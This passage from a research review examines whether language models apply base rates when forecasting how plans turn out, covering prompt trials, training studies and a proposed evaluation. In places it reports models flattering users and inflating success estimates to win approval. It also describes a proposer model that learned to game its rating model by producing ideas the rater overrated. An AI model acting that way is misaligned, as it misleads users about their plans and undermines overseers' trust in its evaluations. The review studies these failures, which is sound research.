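A model that overestimates its chance of fixing a bug may still judge a café plan well, because its training data probably includes a lot about how cafés have fared, even though it can't include the model's own later record. Similarly, the human durations that mislead a model about its own work are the right reference class for a user who plans to write a book. Although these models were overconfident about themselves, most of the models in Vivalt's study gave well-calibrated ranges for other people's experiments.

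A model's judgments of its own kind of work can err in either direction, and its role may also matter. In Barkan and colleagues' tests on longer software tasks, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to watch an attempt in progress. Its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the true success rate of 27%. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast doesn't prove that watching makes a model more pessimistic than working does.

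Only one small test compared a model's judgments of its own work with its judgments of another's. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review their own and each other's fixes on 25 tasks. Both models rated GPT's fixes higher. GPT gave its own fixes a 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. GPT's fixes did work more often across the full 100 tasks, so the ratings may reflect a difference in quality rather than favouritism. Both models were still far too optimistic about both sets of fixes.

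## Trials of prompts and of retrieved comparison cases

If a model knows how similar plans turned out but leaves that knowledge out of a forecast, it might be enough to add a sentence to the prompt asking how often similar plans succeed. Researchers have tested such sentences mainly on forecasting questions, and hardly ever on plans. Other researchers have put similar past cases, with their outcomes, into the prompt.

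### Asking for a base rate

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions, using four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the other 37 added an instruction or reworded the request. The table shows the control and five of the others. A negative change means a better Brier score.

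| Prompt | Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Give a probability | – | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Frequency-based reasoning | Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | 42.7% | 15.2 points |
| Base rate first | Start from how often similar events happened, then adjust for this case | −0.011 | 42.8% | 15.9 points |
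| Premortem | Imagine that the event happened, then that it didn't, and explain both | −0.008 | 46.9% | 15.4 points |
| Several reference classes | Estimate the rate in several classes and weight them by relevance | −0.004 | 44.3% | 13.9 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior probability and update it after each piece of information | +0.030 | 47.6% | 19.9 points |

"Base rate first" is almost a definition of the outside view, and its estimated effect is in the right direction. But with 37 comparisons, about two should look significant by chance alone, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Only two effects survived, and both were harmful. One was the Bayesian prompt, and the other told the model to write five candidate answers and select the best (+0.033). (The researchers seem to have applied the correction twice. A single correction leads to the same conclusion,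 with a p-value of 0.13 for the frequency prompt.)

Asking for base rates could still help, because a trial with only 100 questions could easily miss a real gain of 0.014 in Brier score. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so a gain of that size is about 6%. For comparison, an hour of training improved human forecasters' scores by 6% to 11% in the intelligence tournaments.

A simpler analysis did find significant gains from the frequency prompt, the base-rate-first prompt, and a prompt that had the model state a general principle before answering. But this analysis treated every forecast as independent, which overstates the evidence because four models answering the same question will often be wrong together.

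Knowing the base rate could also have improved the answers to some of the questions only a little. One asked whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature on 15 December than a week earlier, for which the obvious base rate is close to 50%. A model's first guess may be much further from the success rate of new restaurants, so the same instruction could matter more for a restaurant plan.

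Giving the model a role had even less effect. Telling it that it was a superforecaster changed the score by −0.001. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study with a similar result, in which 162 personas did not make models more accurate on 2,410 factual questions.

### Longer prompts and explicit updating

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the instructions that had looked promising in the simpler analysis. They also tried prompts from other papers and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt generators. They added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini.

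The longest combination drawn from research on human judgment had the model consider base rates, list pros and cons, imagine success and failure, and estimate how many of 100 similar cases would succeed. It improved the Brier score by 0.009. Combining the base-rate-first prompt with the frequency question lowered the average forecast to 38% but improved the score by only 0.004, and combining it with step-by-step reasoning made no difference. None of the gains was significant. This is discouraging because the researchers had picked the ingredients using the same 100 questions, which should have favoured the combinations.

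One prompt in the second study, written by superforecasters for an earlier project, made forecasts significantly worse (+0.023). It had the model state the odds of an event, think of two or three related events, re-estimate the odds given each one, and then give a final estimate.

The superforecasters' prompt and the Bayesian one both required a series of explicit updates, and a model can count the same evidence more than once in such a series. If three news reports of the same development each seem to double the odds, updating on all three raises a 50% chance to 89%, but counting the development once would raise it only to 67%.

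Double counting would explain why the Bayesian prompt pushed forecasts so far from 50%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. Extreme forecasts can't fully explain the problem, because step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts away from 50% and came with a slightly better score.

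Telling these models to apply Bayes' rule step by step made their forecasts worse in the trial, but the rule is still the right way to combine a base rate with evidence.

### The same request to newer models

Newer models forecast much better. Vivalt tested whether a similar request helps six of them, ranging from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra, predict the effects of economic policies. One alternative prompt told the models to consider the relevant literature using a structured reference class, and another told them to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither systematically improved accuracy across the six models.

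When Vivalt simply repeated the original request, Claude Fable 5's mean squared error fell by about 8% and GPT-5.1's rose by about 10%. The other four models' errors changed by less than 3%. Small gains from a prompt would therefore have been hard to distinguish from this variation, at least for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.1.

This result may mean that the models already use reference classes without being told, which would make the instruction redundant, or that they lack the data. The models had no web access, so the instruction couldn't supply information missing from their training data, such as the results of tutoring trials in West Africa.

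The first reading fits the finding that the models' forecasts under the original prompt were more accurate than a forecast based on the average effect of other experiments. The second fits the results from *SciPredict*, where background notes written by experts improved predictions of scientific experiments but notes that models wrote for themselves usually didn't. Both could be true, since a model may use the reference classes it knows and have nothing to add for the rest. Supplying real data would help to separate the two readings, because better forecasts would show that the models were missing information or failing to use it.

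A reminder may have more to correct when a model reads a founder's pitch instead of a neutral registration, but nobody has tested this.

### Warning a model about optimism

A cruder correction is to tell the model that it is too hopeful. Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and told it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, which they report as a fall of 3.6 points.

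They compare this with the model's Skew of 10, the mismatch between its success and failure estimates, and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias. But the two numbers measure different things. The mean of 49.5% is close to GPT-5.4's chance of success averaged over both questions, which was 49%. If that is what it represents, the forecasts could have become 3.6 points less hopeful with no change in Skew:

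| | Success estimate | Failure estimate | Average chance of success | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 54.2% | 55.5% | 49.35% | +9.7 |
| After the warning (invented) | 50.6% | 59.1% | 45.75% | +9.7 |

The warning changed the estimates somewhat, but because the scenarios were invented, nobody can tell whether it improved them. It also gave the model the direction of the adjustment but not the size.

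### Premortems for models

A premortem prompt also doesn't supply a base rate, but it might uncover a specific flaw in the plan. Loweimi and colleagues recommend premortems for high-stakes tasks, to expose hidden assumptions before anyone commits to a plan. They add that the general principles behind their advice "are not evidence that it works".

No published trial seems to have run a premortem on real business, research or policy plans and then scored the model's probabilities against the outcomes. Schoenegger and colleagues came closest, but their questions weren't about plans, and their prompt had the model imagine success as well as failure, whereas Klein's exercise covers only failure. Imagining success may be why the average forecast rose slightly, from 45.3% to 46.9%, since imagining only failure would presumably lower it.

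*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) uses another two-sided version. The model is prompted to suppose that the consensus forecast turned out badly wrong, first because it was too high and then because it was too low, and to work backwards each time to the assumption that failed. This avoids pushing every forecast down, so it suits models whose forecasts may be too pessimistic as well as those whose forecasts are too optimistic.

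The best results for premortem-like prompts come from agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools. *SIMMER* (2026) tested a prompt that told GPT-5.4 to run a set of checks on what could go wrong before writing a plan. Across 100 tasks, the prompt reduced failures by about 1.5 per plan, and irreversible failures fell from 0.55 to 0.37 per plan. The test didn't measure whether the model could estimate how likely a plan was to work.

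In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an agent criticise and revise its plan before acting on it. To guide the criticism, they collected tasks that the agent had sometimes completed and sometimes failed. A model compared the attempts and summarised the causes of failure, which the researchers reduced to three: not checking every condition of the task, choosing the wrong tool, and reading sources too superficially. They then ran GPT-4.1 on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that involves web searches and documents.

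| Version of the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 76 (46%) |
| With review and replanning, but no list of past errors | 83 (50%) |
| With review, replanning and the list | 96 (58%) |

The seven extra tasks from unguided review could easily be due to chance. Adding the list of past errors brought 13 more. With one attempt per task, that difference is also uncertain, but it suggests that criticism works better when it draws on a record of past mistakes. The list includes causes of failure but not how often each occurs, so it is not a base rate.

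### Reasons against any plan

A model asked to explain why a plan failed will nearly always find an explanation. A café could fail because of high rent, a new competitor or a bad winter, but those reasons also apply to cafés that will do well. A convincing list of reasons is therefore very weak evidence that the plan is bad.

Suppose that 80 of 100 plans will fail, and that a premortem finds a serious-looking flaw in 90% of the plans that will fail and 85% of those that will succeed. It flags 72 failures and 17 successes, so 81% of the flagged plans fail, hardly more than the 80% that fail overall. If it flagged only 30% of the plans that will succeed, 92% of the flagged plans would fail. A user can't tell which kind of premortem they have by reading one list of flaws, however specific the flaws sound.

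PreFlect's reviewer found critical errors in 74% of the updated plans it examined. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that agents plan badly, but the figure could also come from a reviewer that objects to most plans, good or bad. The researchers could test this by letting the agent carry out the flagged plans unchanged and counting how many work.

Asking a model for flaws can reveal real ones, as it did with the maths problems that Li and colleagues used. But when GPT-5.2-Codex was asked for flaws in software fixes, its confidence fell by about the same amount for good and bad fixes. Plans may be more like the software fixes, because most of the reasons a café might fail, for example, depend on facts that its plan doesn't contain.

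For someone revising a plan, finding one real problem may be worth reading a few irrelevant objections. But an investor who lowers the estimated chance of success with every objection will be too pessimistic about good plans.

### Retrieving similar startups

Fox relied on memory to find curriculum teams to compare with Kahneman's. A computer can instead select comparison cases mechanically by searching a database. Maarouf, Bakiaj and Feuerriegel (2026) tried this in *Predicting Startup Success Using Large Language Models* with 4,034 young American startups. They used information from before the end of 2015 to predict which startups would be sold, list on a stock exchange or raise more money in the following five years. About 35% of the startups did at least one of these.

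A program turned each startup's written description and basic facts, such as its age, industry and number of founders, into a list of numbers, so that similar startups had similar numbers. For each new startup, it found the closest matches among startups whose outcomes could be shown to the model and put them into the prompt, each labelled as a success or a failure. Gemini 2.0 Flash then answered "success" or "failure" for the new startup.

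The researchers compared this with giving the model no examples, random examples, or a set of examples half of which came from the same sector. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model identified. Guessing scores 50%. The last column is an estimate from the published precision and recall.

| Examples in the prompt | Balanced accuracy | Startups predicted to succeed |
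|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 36% |
| 50 at random | 70.2% | 41% |
| 50, half from the same sector | 69.6% | 34% |
| 50 most similar | 71.3% | 40% |

Examples clearly helped, but similarity added only about one percentage point to what random examples achieved. Results varied by one to two points between random splits of the data, so that advantage is uncertain. (The paper's text gives an advantage of 1.7 points, but it seems to use the score for the sector-based examples by mistake.)

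The model may mainly be using the examples to learn patterns that hold across the whole dataset. For instance, 42% of the startups with a LinkedIn page succeeded, against 17% of those without one, and a model could learn that from almost any 50 startups. If it were using the examples as a reference class, one might expect close matches to have helped much more than random ones.

The researchers replaced company names with "this company", but Gemini's training data postdates the outcomes, and it may have identified some companies from their descriptions. That would raise its accuracy with or without examples, so leakage is a smaller concern for the comparison between the two conditions than for the scores themselves.

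The method also needs data on more than the 50 startups used as examples, because the program chose them from about 3,200. An investor with records of only a few dozen past deals would have far fewer close matches.

### Half the examples were successes

The program always selected equal numbers of successful and failed startups as examples, so a prompt with 50 examples had 25 of each, although only 35% of the startups in the data succeeded. Maarouf and colleagues chose this balance because they worried that a prompt full of failures would lead the model to reflect the overall failure rate instead of learning what sets successful startups apart.

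That choice makes sense for sorting startups, but it removes each sector's success rate, which is the information reference class forecasting needs most. In the data, about 50% of health care startups succeeded, compared with 33% of those in communication services. A model shown 25 successes and 25 failures for each could not infer this difference from the proportions.

A version closer to Flyvbjerg's procedure would retrieve the 50 most similar startups regardless of outcome and count the successes. If 12 had succeeded, the base rate would be 24%, though with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 14% to 37%. The model would then adjust the base rate for the details of the new startup.

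A model given equal numbers of successes and failures as examples can still provide a usable probability if someone corrects for the true success rate afterwards. Suppose the model assumes that both outcomes are equally common and gives a startup a 60% chance of success, or odds of 3 to 2. Multiplying those odds by the sample's actual odds of success, 35 to 65, gives a probability of about 45%. Maarouf and colleagues also cite studies that put the failure rate of startups at around 90%, which would reduce the probability to 14%. Their model answered in a single word, so the experiment can't show whether its probabilities needed this correction.

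## Trials of training

A prompt brings in the outside view only when someone thinks to ask for it, but training could make a model use it by default. Researchers can give a model questions whose outcomes they already know and reward accurate forecasts. They don't have to mention base rates, because a model that ignores them will score badly.

### Why a good score requires the base rate

In this kind of training, the model gets a question about an event that happened after its training data ended and generates several answers, each with a probability. A program rewards each answer based on how its probability compares with the outcome, for example by giving a higher reward for a lower Brier score. The program then adjusts the model to make answers with higher rewards more likely.

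Suppose the questions concern ventures, 20% of which succeed, and the model can't tell good ones from bad. If it states the same probability p every time, its average Brier score is

0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × p² = 0.16 + (p − 0.2)²

The model gets its best possible average score, 0.16, by stating 20%. Stating 70% would give it a much worse score of 0.41. The reward is therefore highest when the model states the base rate, even if the phrase "base rate" never appears in training.

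The reward also favours using details to the extent that they predict the outcome. In the earlier example of ventures with a 10% success rate, 25% of those with a pilot customer succeeded, compared with about 5% of the others. A model that predicts 10% every time scores 0.090, and one that uses the two rates scores 0.083.

Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters do best by stating their honest probabilities. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that proper rules for probabilities reward both calibration and sharpness (making forecasts as definite as the evidence allows). Rewarding correct yes-or-no answers isn't enough, because a model that always predicts failure would be correct on 80% of these ventures, whether it thought each had a 5% or a 45% chance of success.

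### Learning to compare research ideas

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. The 11,488 pairs came from public leaderboards, mostly for language tasks, and the researchers removed the results from the descriptions. In the simplest version of the training, they showed the model the correct answer for each pair. In other versions, the model wrote out its reasoning and received a reward for naming the winner.

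The table shows results before and after training. As in Wen and colleagues' test, the model has to pick the winner in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. The calibration gap is the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Correct answers | Brier score | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, answer only | 20% → 77% | 0.251 → 0.168 | 9 → 14 points |
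| Qwen3, with reasoning | 25% → 69–73% | 0.264 → 0.176–0.219 | 14 → 16–20 points |
| Llama 3.1, answer only | 30% → 57% | 0.269 → 0.213 | 16 → 12 points |

GPT-5, which had no training on these pairs, got 61% right. The researchers report that training lowered Brier scores from about 0.25–0.26 to 0.16–0.21, which is close to the figures in the table. Giving each idea a 50% chance would score 0.25, so the untrained models did no better than that.

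Qwen3 became much better at picking winners and its Brier score improved, but its calibration gap grew, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. The reward in the reasoning versions may have contributed, because it was the same for a correct answer whether the model was 51% or 99% sure.

The gap before training may also look too small, because the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over the two orders. A model that always gives the first idea a 90% chance would average 50% and be right half the time, so it would look perfectly calibrated even though its probabilities depend only on the order of the ideas.

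Some of the skill carried over to new areas. The researchers tested the models on 705 pairs of ideas from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The best trained version of Qwen3 got 49% right, against 46% for GPT-5. The Qwen3 model chose the same idea whichever order the two were shown in for about 80% of the pairs, and it was right on about 61% of those, compared with 81% on language tasks. On the pairs that Wen and colleagues collected, it got 67% right, while GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning got about 51%.

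The models also learned that newer ideas usually win. In training pairs with ideas from different years, the newer one won about three times in four. The answer-only version of Qwen3 was right on 85% of test pairs when the newer idea had won and 70% when the older idea had won. The tendency of newer ideas to win is a useful base rate for reading leaderboards, but it can't help a lab choose between two new proposals. On pairs from the same year, which more closely resemble that choice, the model got 65% right.

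Pairwise training can't teach a model how often ideas succeed. Every pair has one winner and one loser, so half the ideas win whether 2% or 80% of them would have been worth the effort.

### Training general forecasters

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B on a much broader set of outcomes. Other models turned about 248,000 news articles into questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date, and about 52,000 questions remained after filtering. Qwen3-8B gave a short answer to each and estimated the probability that its answer was correct.

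Their experiments show how the reward affects what a model learns. Rewarding only correct answers made its probabilities so bad that it would have scored better by always stating zero confidence. They also tried a version of the Brier score that pays 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated probability. This keeps the model honest but pays very little for difficult guesses. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of

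0.1 × (1 − 0.9²) − 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.01

The model could earn a reward of zero by answering "Unknown" with no confidence, and it did so in about 40% of cases. Adding one point for each correct answer raises the expected reward for the guess from 0.01 to 0.11. The best probability to state is still 10%, because the extra point doesn't depend on it. With this combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved.

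Leakage was a serious problem, because more than 40% of the questions selected from the articles contained their own answers. The researchers rewrote or removed these questions, and they found that training on the uncleaned set made the model worse. They also used archived news instead of a live search engine, showed the model only articles from at least a month before each outcome, and trained it on events up to April 2025.

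They then tested it on 302 questions from May to August 2025, taken from different news outlets. The trained model got a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a far larger model from OpenAI. Its calibration also improved on tests of factual knowledge and science unrelated to forecasting.

None of this shows that the model would judge plans better. Training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve its answers to yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the researchers added about 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the final training set. A question about a plan, such as whether a café will survive, can also be answered yes or no, but it usually comes with the founder's argument for yes.

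### Forecast-Dojo and the outside view

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a training environment from 1,568 events on the prediction market Polymarket and 18.8 million news articles. A model forecasts each event on several past dates, and for each forecast it can search only for articles dated up to that day. The training events ended before March 2026, and the test events began after that. The researchers also screened the articles for leaked outcomes and hid the market's prices from the model.

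They used this environment to train a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters to imitate the research and forecasts of a larger Qwen3 model on 1,028 events. They did not reward it for good forecasts. After training, its accuracy on 230 later events rose from 35% to 43%, and it used its research tools more than twice as often.

Training improved the model's Brier score, which adds up the errors for every possible outcome, from 0.924 to 0.749 on a scale from 0 to 2. Giving every outcome the same chance would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse. On yes-or-no questions, the trained model scored 0.539, worse than the 0.5 it would have scored by always saying 50%. Training greatly improved a poor forecaster, but a model that had learned to fall back on a sensible starting probability should do at least as well as one that always says 50%.

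In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues instructed all the forecasting agents, including the 12 models in the main comparison, to "Set the outside view first". They did not test the agents without this step, so the paper provides no evidence that it helps.

### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer flattering answers and companies train models on those preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three small models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. After the base stage, the models learned first to imitate example answers, then from pairs of a better and a worse answer. The table shows how often the models validated users, avoided giving direct advice or accepted a doubtful premise, averaged over several tests.

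| Model | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy came before preference training. Across these tests and two others, one on opinions and one on factual questions, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But different kinds of sycophancy appear at different stages. Accepting the user's premise, which matters most when someone asks how to carry out a bad plan, was already common in the base models.

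However, for all three models, the answers marked as better leaned more towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, judging by an internal signal that the researchers had linked to flattery. The models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in the earlier stage, though. Larger models had written many of those examples and may have learned to flatter from their own preference training, but the researchers can't trace this influence.

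Yang and colleagues did not test a reward for users' approval of feedback on their own plans, which could have a much stronger effect. Suppose 20% of plans succeed and a model can't tell them apart. Users approve of 80% of its answers if it always gives a 70% chance of success, but only 50% if it gives an honest 20%. Approval favours the inflated forecast, although its Brier score is 0.41 instead of 0.16. If the reward is the approval rate minus a weight times the Brier score, honesty pays only when the weight is above 1.2:

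(0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (0.41 − 0.16) = 1.2

Dropping the approval reward wouldn't stop a model from flattering users if it had already learned to do so from the example answers. Rewarding accurate probabilities might not stop it either, because the reward applies only to the number. A model could learn to give a plan a 15% chance of success when asked for a forecast and still call the same plan brilliant in conversation. Nobody seems to have tested whether accuracy training changes the rest of the answer.

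### How training can teach the wrong rate

A model could learn to quote the base rate for every plan and ignore the evidence about each one. In the example with pilot customers, using the evidence improved the Brier score by only 0.007, from 0.090 to 0.083. Random successes and failures might hide such a small gain during training. This resembles Chandak and colleagues' model answering "Unknown", but their extra point for correct answers wouldn't solve the problem here. If every plan in the class is more likely to fail than succeed, always predicting failure gives the most correct answers. The model would need evidence that better distinguishes plans that will succeed from those that will fail, or many more examples.

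The rate may also go out of date. For the Product Hunt launches, a model that had learned the 2020 rate would have predicted more than twice as many successes in 2022 as there were. Chandak and colleagues note that training sets also become less useful over time, because the outcomes may already be in newer models' training data.

Using the forecasts to choose plans makes this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model proposed changes to how other language models are built and trained, and a second model predicted how much each change would help. The predictor was not trained, but it could read the results of past experiments. The proposer was rewarded for ideas that the predictor rated highly, so it began to propose more ideas that the predictor overrated. When the set of past results was fixed, the predictor eventually ranked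 proposals worse than chance.

The researchers largely prevented this by running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the real results to the predictor's records. Business plans could have the same problem. If founders revise their pitches until a model scores them highly, features that once distinguished good ventures will appear in bad ones too, and the model will need data on new outcomes to detect the change.

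Failures missing from the records are harder to detect. Suppose 20 of 100 plans succeed, and researchers find records of all 20 successes but only 20 of the 80 failures. Half the plans in their training set are successes, so a model that learns this rate perfectly will predict a 50% chance of success for each plan. It will look perfectly calibrated on test plans from the same records. On all 100 plans, its Brier score would be 0.25, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 20%, the true rate.

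*Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions* (2024) warns that incomplete historical data could bias its models in this way. The best model, trained on past interventions, correctly predicted the direction of an effect 79% of the time. If most recorded interventions had worked, a model could get a similar score by always predicting success.

### Training on complete plans

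No published study seems to have trained a language model on complete business or policy plans with known outcomes. *CrunchLLM* (2025) comes fairly close for startups, but it used company records and descriptions from the Crunchbase database instead of founders' plans. The food-policy models were trained on prompts describing interventions, and the best two used only 75 and 130 of them.

The closest match is in machine learning, where a program sets out every step of an experiment. *MLE-World* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to read a program and a description of its data, then predict what the program would print, including errors and final scores. The model was right for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for much larger models that had only received prompts. It also estimated the chance that each prediction was right, so researchers could run the programs with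 low estimates. Unlike a program, which a computer carries out exactly as written, a founder's plan may change halfway through because the founder loses a supplier or changes the product.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that results from one research setting can help a model predict the outcomes of experiments in another. If this were also true of plans, a model wouldn't need a separate training set for every kind of business or policy, but nobody has shown this outside machine learning.

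Getting outcomes to train on is expensive even in machine learning. Lin and colleagues calculate that a typical training run would need results for 25,600 proposals. At 45 hours per proposal on one advanced chip, that comes to 1,152,000 hours of computing, or more than $16 million. Businesses and policies produce outcomes without an experiment, but those outcomes can take years, and a record of the original plan has to survive along with the result.

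## A test that would separate the two views

No published study seems to have varied a plan's base rate, its persuasiveness and its ownership, and scored models' answers against what happened. The evaluation proposed here would do so. Nobody has run it, and its sample sizes and cutoffs are suggestions.

Suppose that 10% of the café plans in a test succeed and 30% of the dental practice plans do, and that the two kinds are written with equal detail and confidence. A model that takes the outside view should give the dental practices a higher chance of success on average, even if the prompt contains neither rate, and adding the rates should change its estimates little. A model that takes the inside view should rate the two kinds about equally, and should give a plan a higher estimate if it is rewritten as a sales pitch with the same facts.

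### The plans and their versions

The test needs real plans written before anyone knew their outcomes, which must have become known only after the models' training data ended. Researchers would define success in advance, for example as a café still being open after three years. They would then use every plan from a complete list, such as all applications to a loan fund in one year, or a random sample of them, so that failures appear as often as they really happen.

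Many benchmarks use equal numbers of successes and failures instead, which can make a sensible forecaster score badly. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models results from related experiments and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a gene in certain cancer cells. Claude Opus 5 rated true hypotheses above false ones about 75% of the time. Yet its Brier score was no better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, mainly because its probabilities were too low. The test was built so that half the hypotheses were true, whereas the original data were unbalanced. If most hypotheses in the original data were false, the models may have used a base rate that was reasonable for biology but wrong for this test.

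Each model would see every plan in seven versions, each in a separate conversation.

| Version | Content |
|---|---|
| 1. Reference | Neutral summary of a stranger's plan, no base rate, request for a probability |
| 2. Pitch | As 1, but written to persuade |
| 3. Own plan | As 1, but the user says the plan is theirs |
| 4. Correct rate | As 1, plus the correct base rate |
| 5. Altered rate | As 1, plus a different base rate |
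| 6. Feedback | As 1, but with an open request for feedback |
| 7. Typical founder | A pitch for the user's own plan, with an open request for feedback |

Versions 2 to 6 each differ from the reference in one respect, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from that change. Version 7 combines three changes because founders usually make all three at once, and their combined effect may be larger than the sum of their separate effects. After each open request, the researchers would ask in the same conversation for the probability that the plan will succeed. They could then check whether the plans that receive praise also receive high probabilities.

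The pitch and the summary must contain the same facts. Whoever writes them shouldn't know the outcome, since a writer who knows a café closed may give its weaknesses more space. A language model can write the summaries only if its training data ended before the outcome.

The altered rate has to be believable, for example 30% instead of 10%, and should come from a source the model can't check, such as a lender's private records. Otherwise, a well-informed model could identify the figure as false and would be right to ignore it.

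### Scoring the answers

The four behaviours that count as supplying the outside view need separate scores. The versions without a base rate show how often a model mentions one unasked. Graders would check the model's reference class against a list the researchers fixed before the test, and its figure against the records. If 40 of 400 similar plans succeeded, any figure from 7% to 13% fits the data. The versions with correct and altered rates show whether a rate changes the verdict. Merely repeating the rate would prove little, since all of Cho and Koshiyama's models could do that.

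The researchers would then measure each model's calibration, ranking ability and Brier score, and compare the results with those of a forecaster who always states the base rate. That base rate should come only from outcomes known when the author wrote the plan. The researchers should also score ranking separately for each kind of plan, so that a model gets no credit for merely predicting that dental practices will outlast cafés.

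### The weight on the base rate

Many answers will fall between the planner's claim and the base rate. A single number, the weight on the base rate, can describe how close the answer is to each. The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because Bayes' rule multiplies odds and logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log-odds of answer = w × log-odds of base rate + (1 − w) × log-odds of claim

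The weight w is 0 if the model repeats the planner's claim and 1 if it repeats the base rate.

Suppose the base rate is 10%, the planner claims an 80% chance of success, and the model answers 55%.

| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| Planner's claim | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| Model's answer | 55% | 11 to 9 | 0.20 |

w = (1.39 − 0.20) ÷ (1.39 + 2.20) ≈ 0.33

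The model's answer is a third of the way from the claim to the base rate.

*Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) credits Grether (1980) with a version of Bayes' rule that gives the prior probability and the evidence separate weights. Base-rate neglect then means putting too little weight on the prior.

### Why one answer can't reveal the weight

The answer of 55% could also come from a model that gives 55% for every plan, or from one that uses the base rate fully but treats the pitch as strong evidence that the plan will succeed. A likelihood ratio of 11 would raise the odds from 1:9 to 11:9, which is also 55%. Changing only the base rate distinguishes the three explanations.

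| Model | Answer with a 10% base rate | Answer with a 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Puts a weight of 0.33 on the base rate | 55% | 66% |
| Uses the base rate fully, with a likelihood ratio of 11 | 55% | 83% |

The researchers should therefore vary both the base rate and the claim over many plans, and fit this equation to the answers:

log-odds of answer = constant + w × log-odds of base rate + v × log-odds of claim

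The constant allows for a model that tends to give high or low answers for every plan, and the two weights no longer have to add up to 1. Every base rate should appear with both modest and bold claims, because if low rates always came with modest claims, nobody could tell whether the rates or the claims had lowered the answers. Shavit sets a similar condition for separating two weights in experiments on people.

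Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, estimated a weight of this kind from varied inputs. They measured how strongly models favoured different answers to a question, then showed the models an outside suggestion, such as a calculator's result. A model that followed Bayes' rule would give its initial preferences a weight of 1. On arithmetic questions, the weights for the nine models ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. The method would also work for plans, although the preferences measured here are not base rates.

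An experiment on intensive-care records comes closer to the altered-rate version. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, kept a patient's current measurements fixed and set the earlier risk estimate in the prompt to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% added 26 percentage points to Qwen3-8B's new estimate of the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within a day. If the new estimate rose from 37% to 63%, the weight on the earlier estimate was about 0.24. In a separate check, adding redundant information moved the estimates by less than one point on average, so extra text alone probably has little effect.

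That weight isn't necessarily too low. The prompt presented the number as the model's own earlier assessment, which up-to-date measurements may make worthless. A model can also be right to give a stated base rate little weight if it already has a better figure.

For this reason, the researchers should also fit a weight to the reference version, which states no rate, using the actual rates for the different kinds of plan. If the model gives the cafés 50% and the dental practices 55%, and the actual rates are 10% and 30%, the model's log-odds differ by 0.20 and the actual log-odds differ by 1.35. The weight is 0.20/1.35, or about 0.15, so the model is hardly using the difference between the two classes.

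### The weight that predicts outcomes

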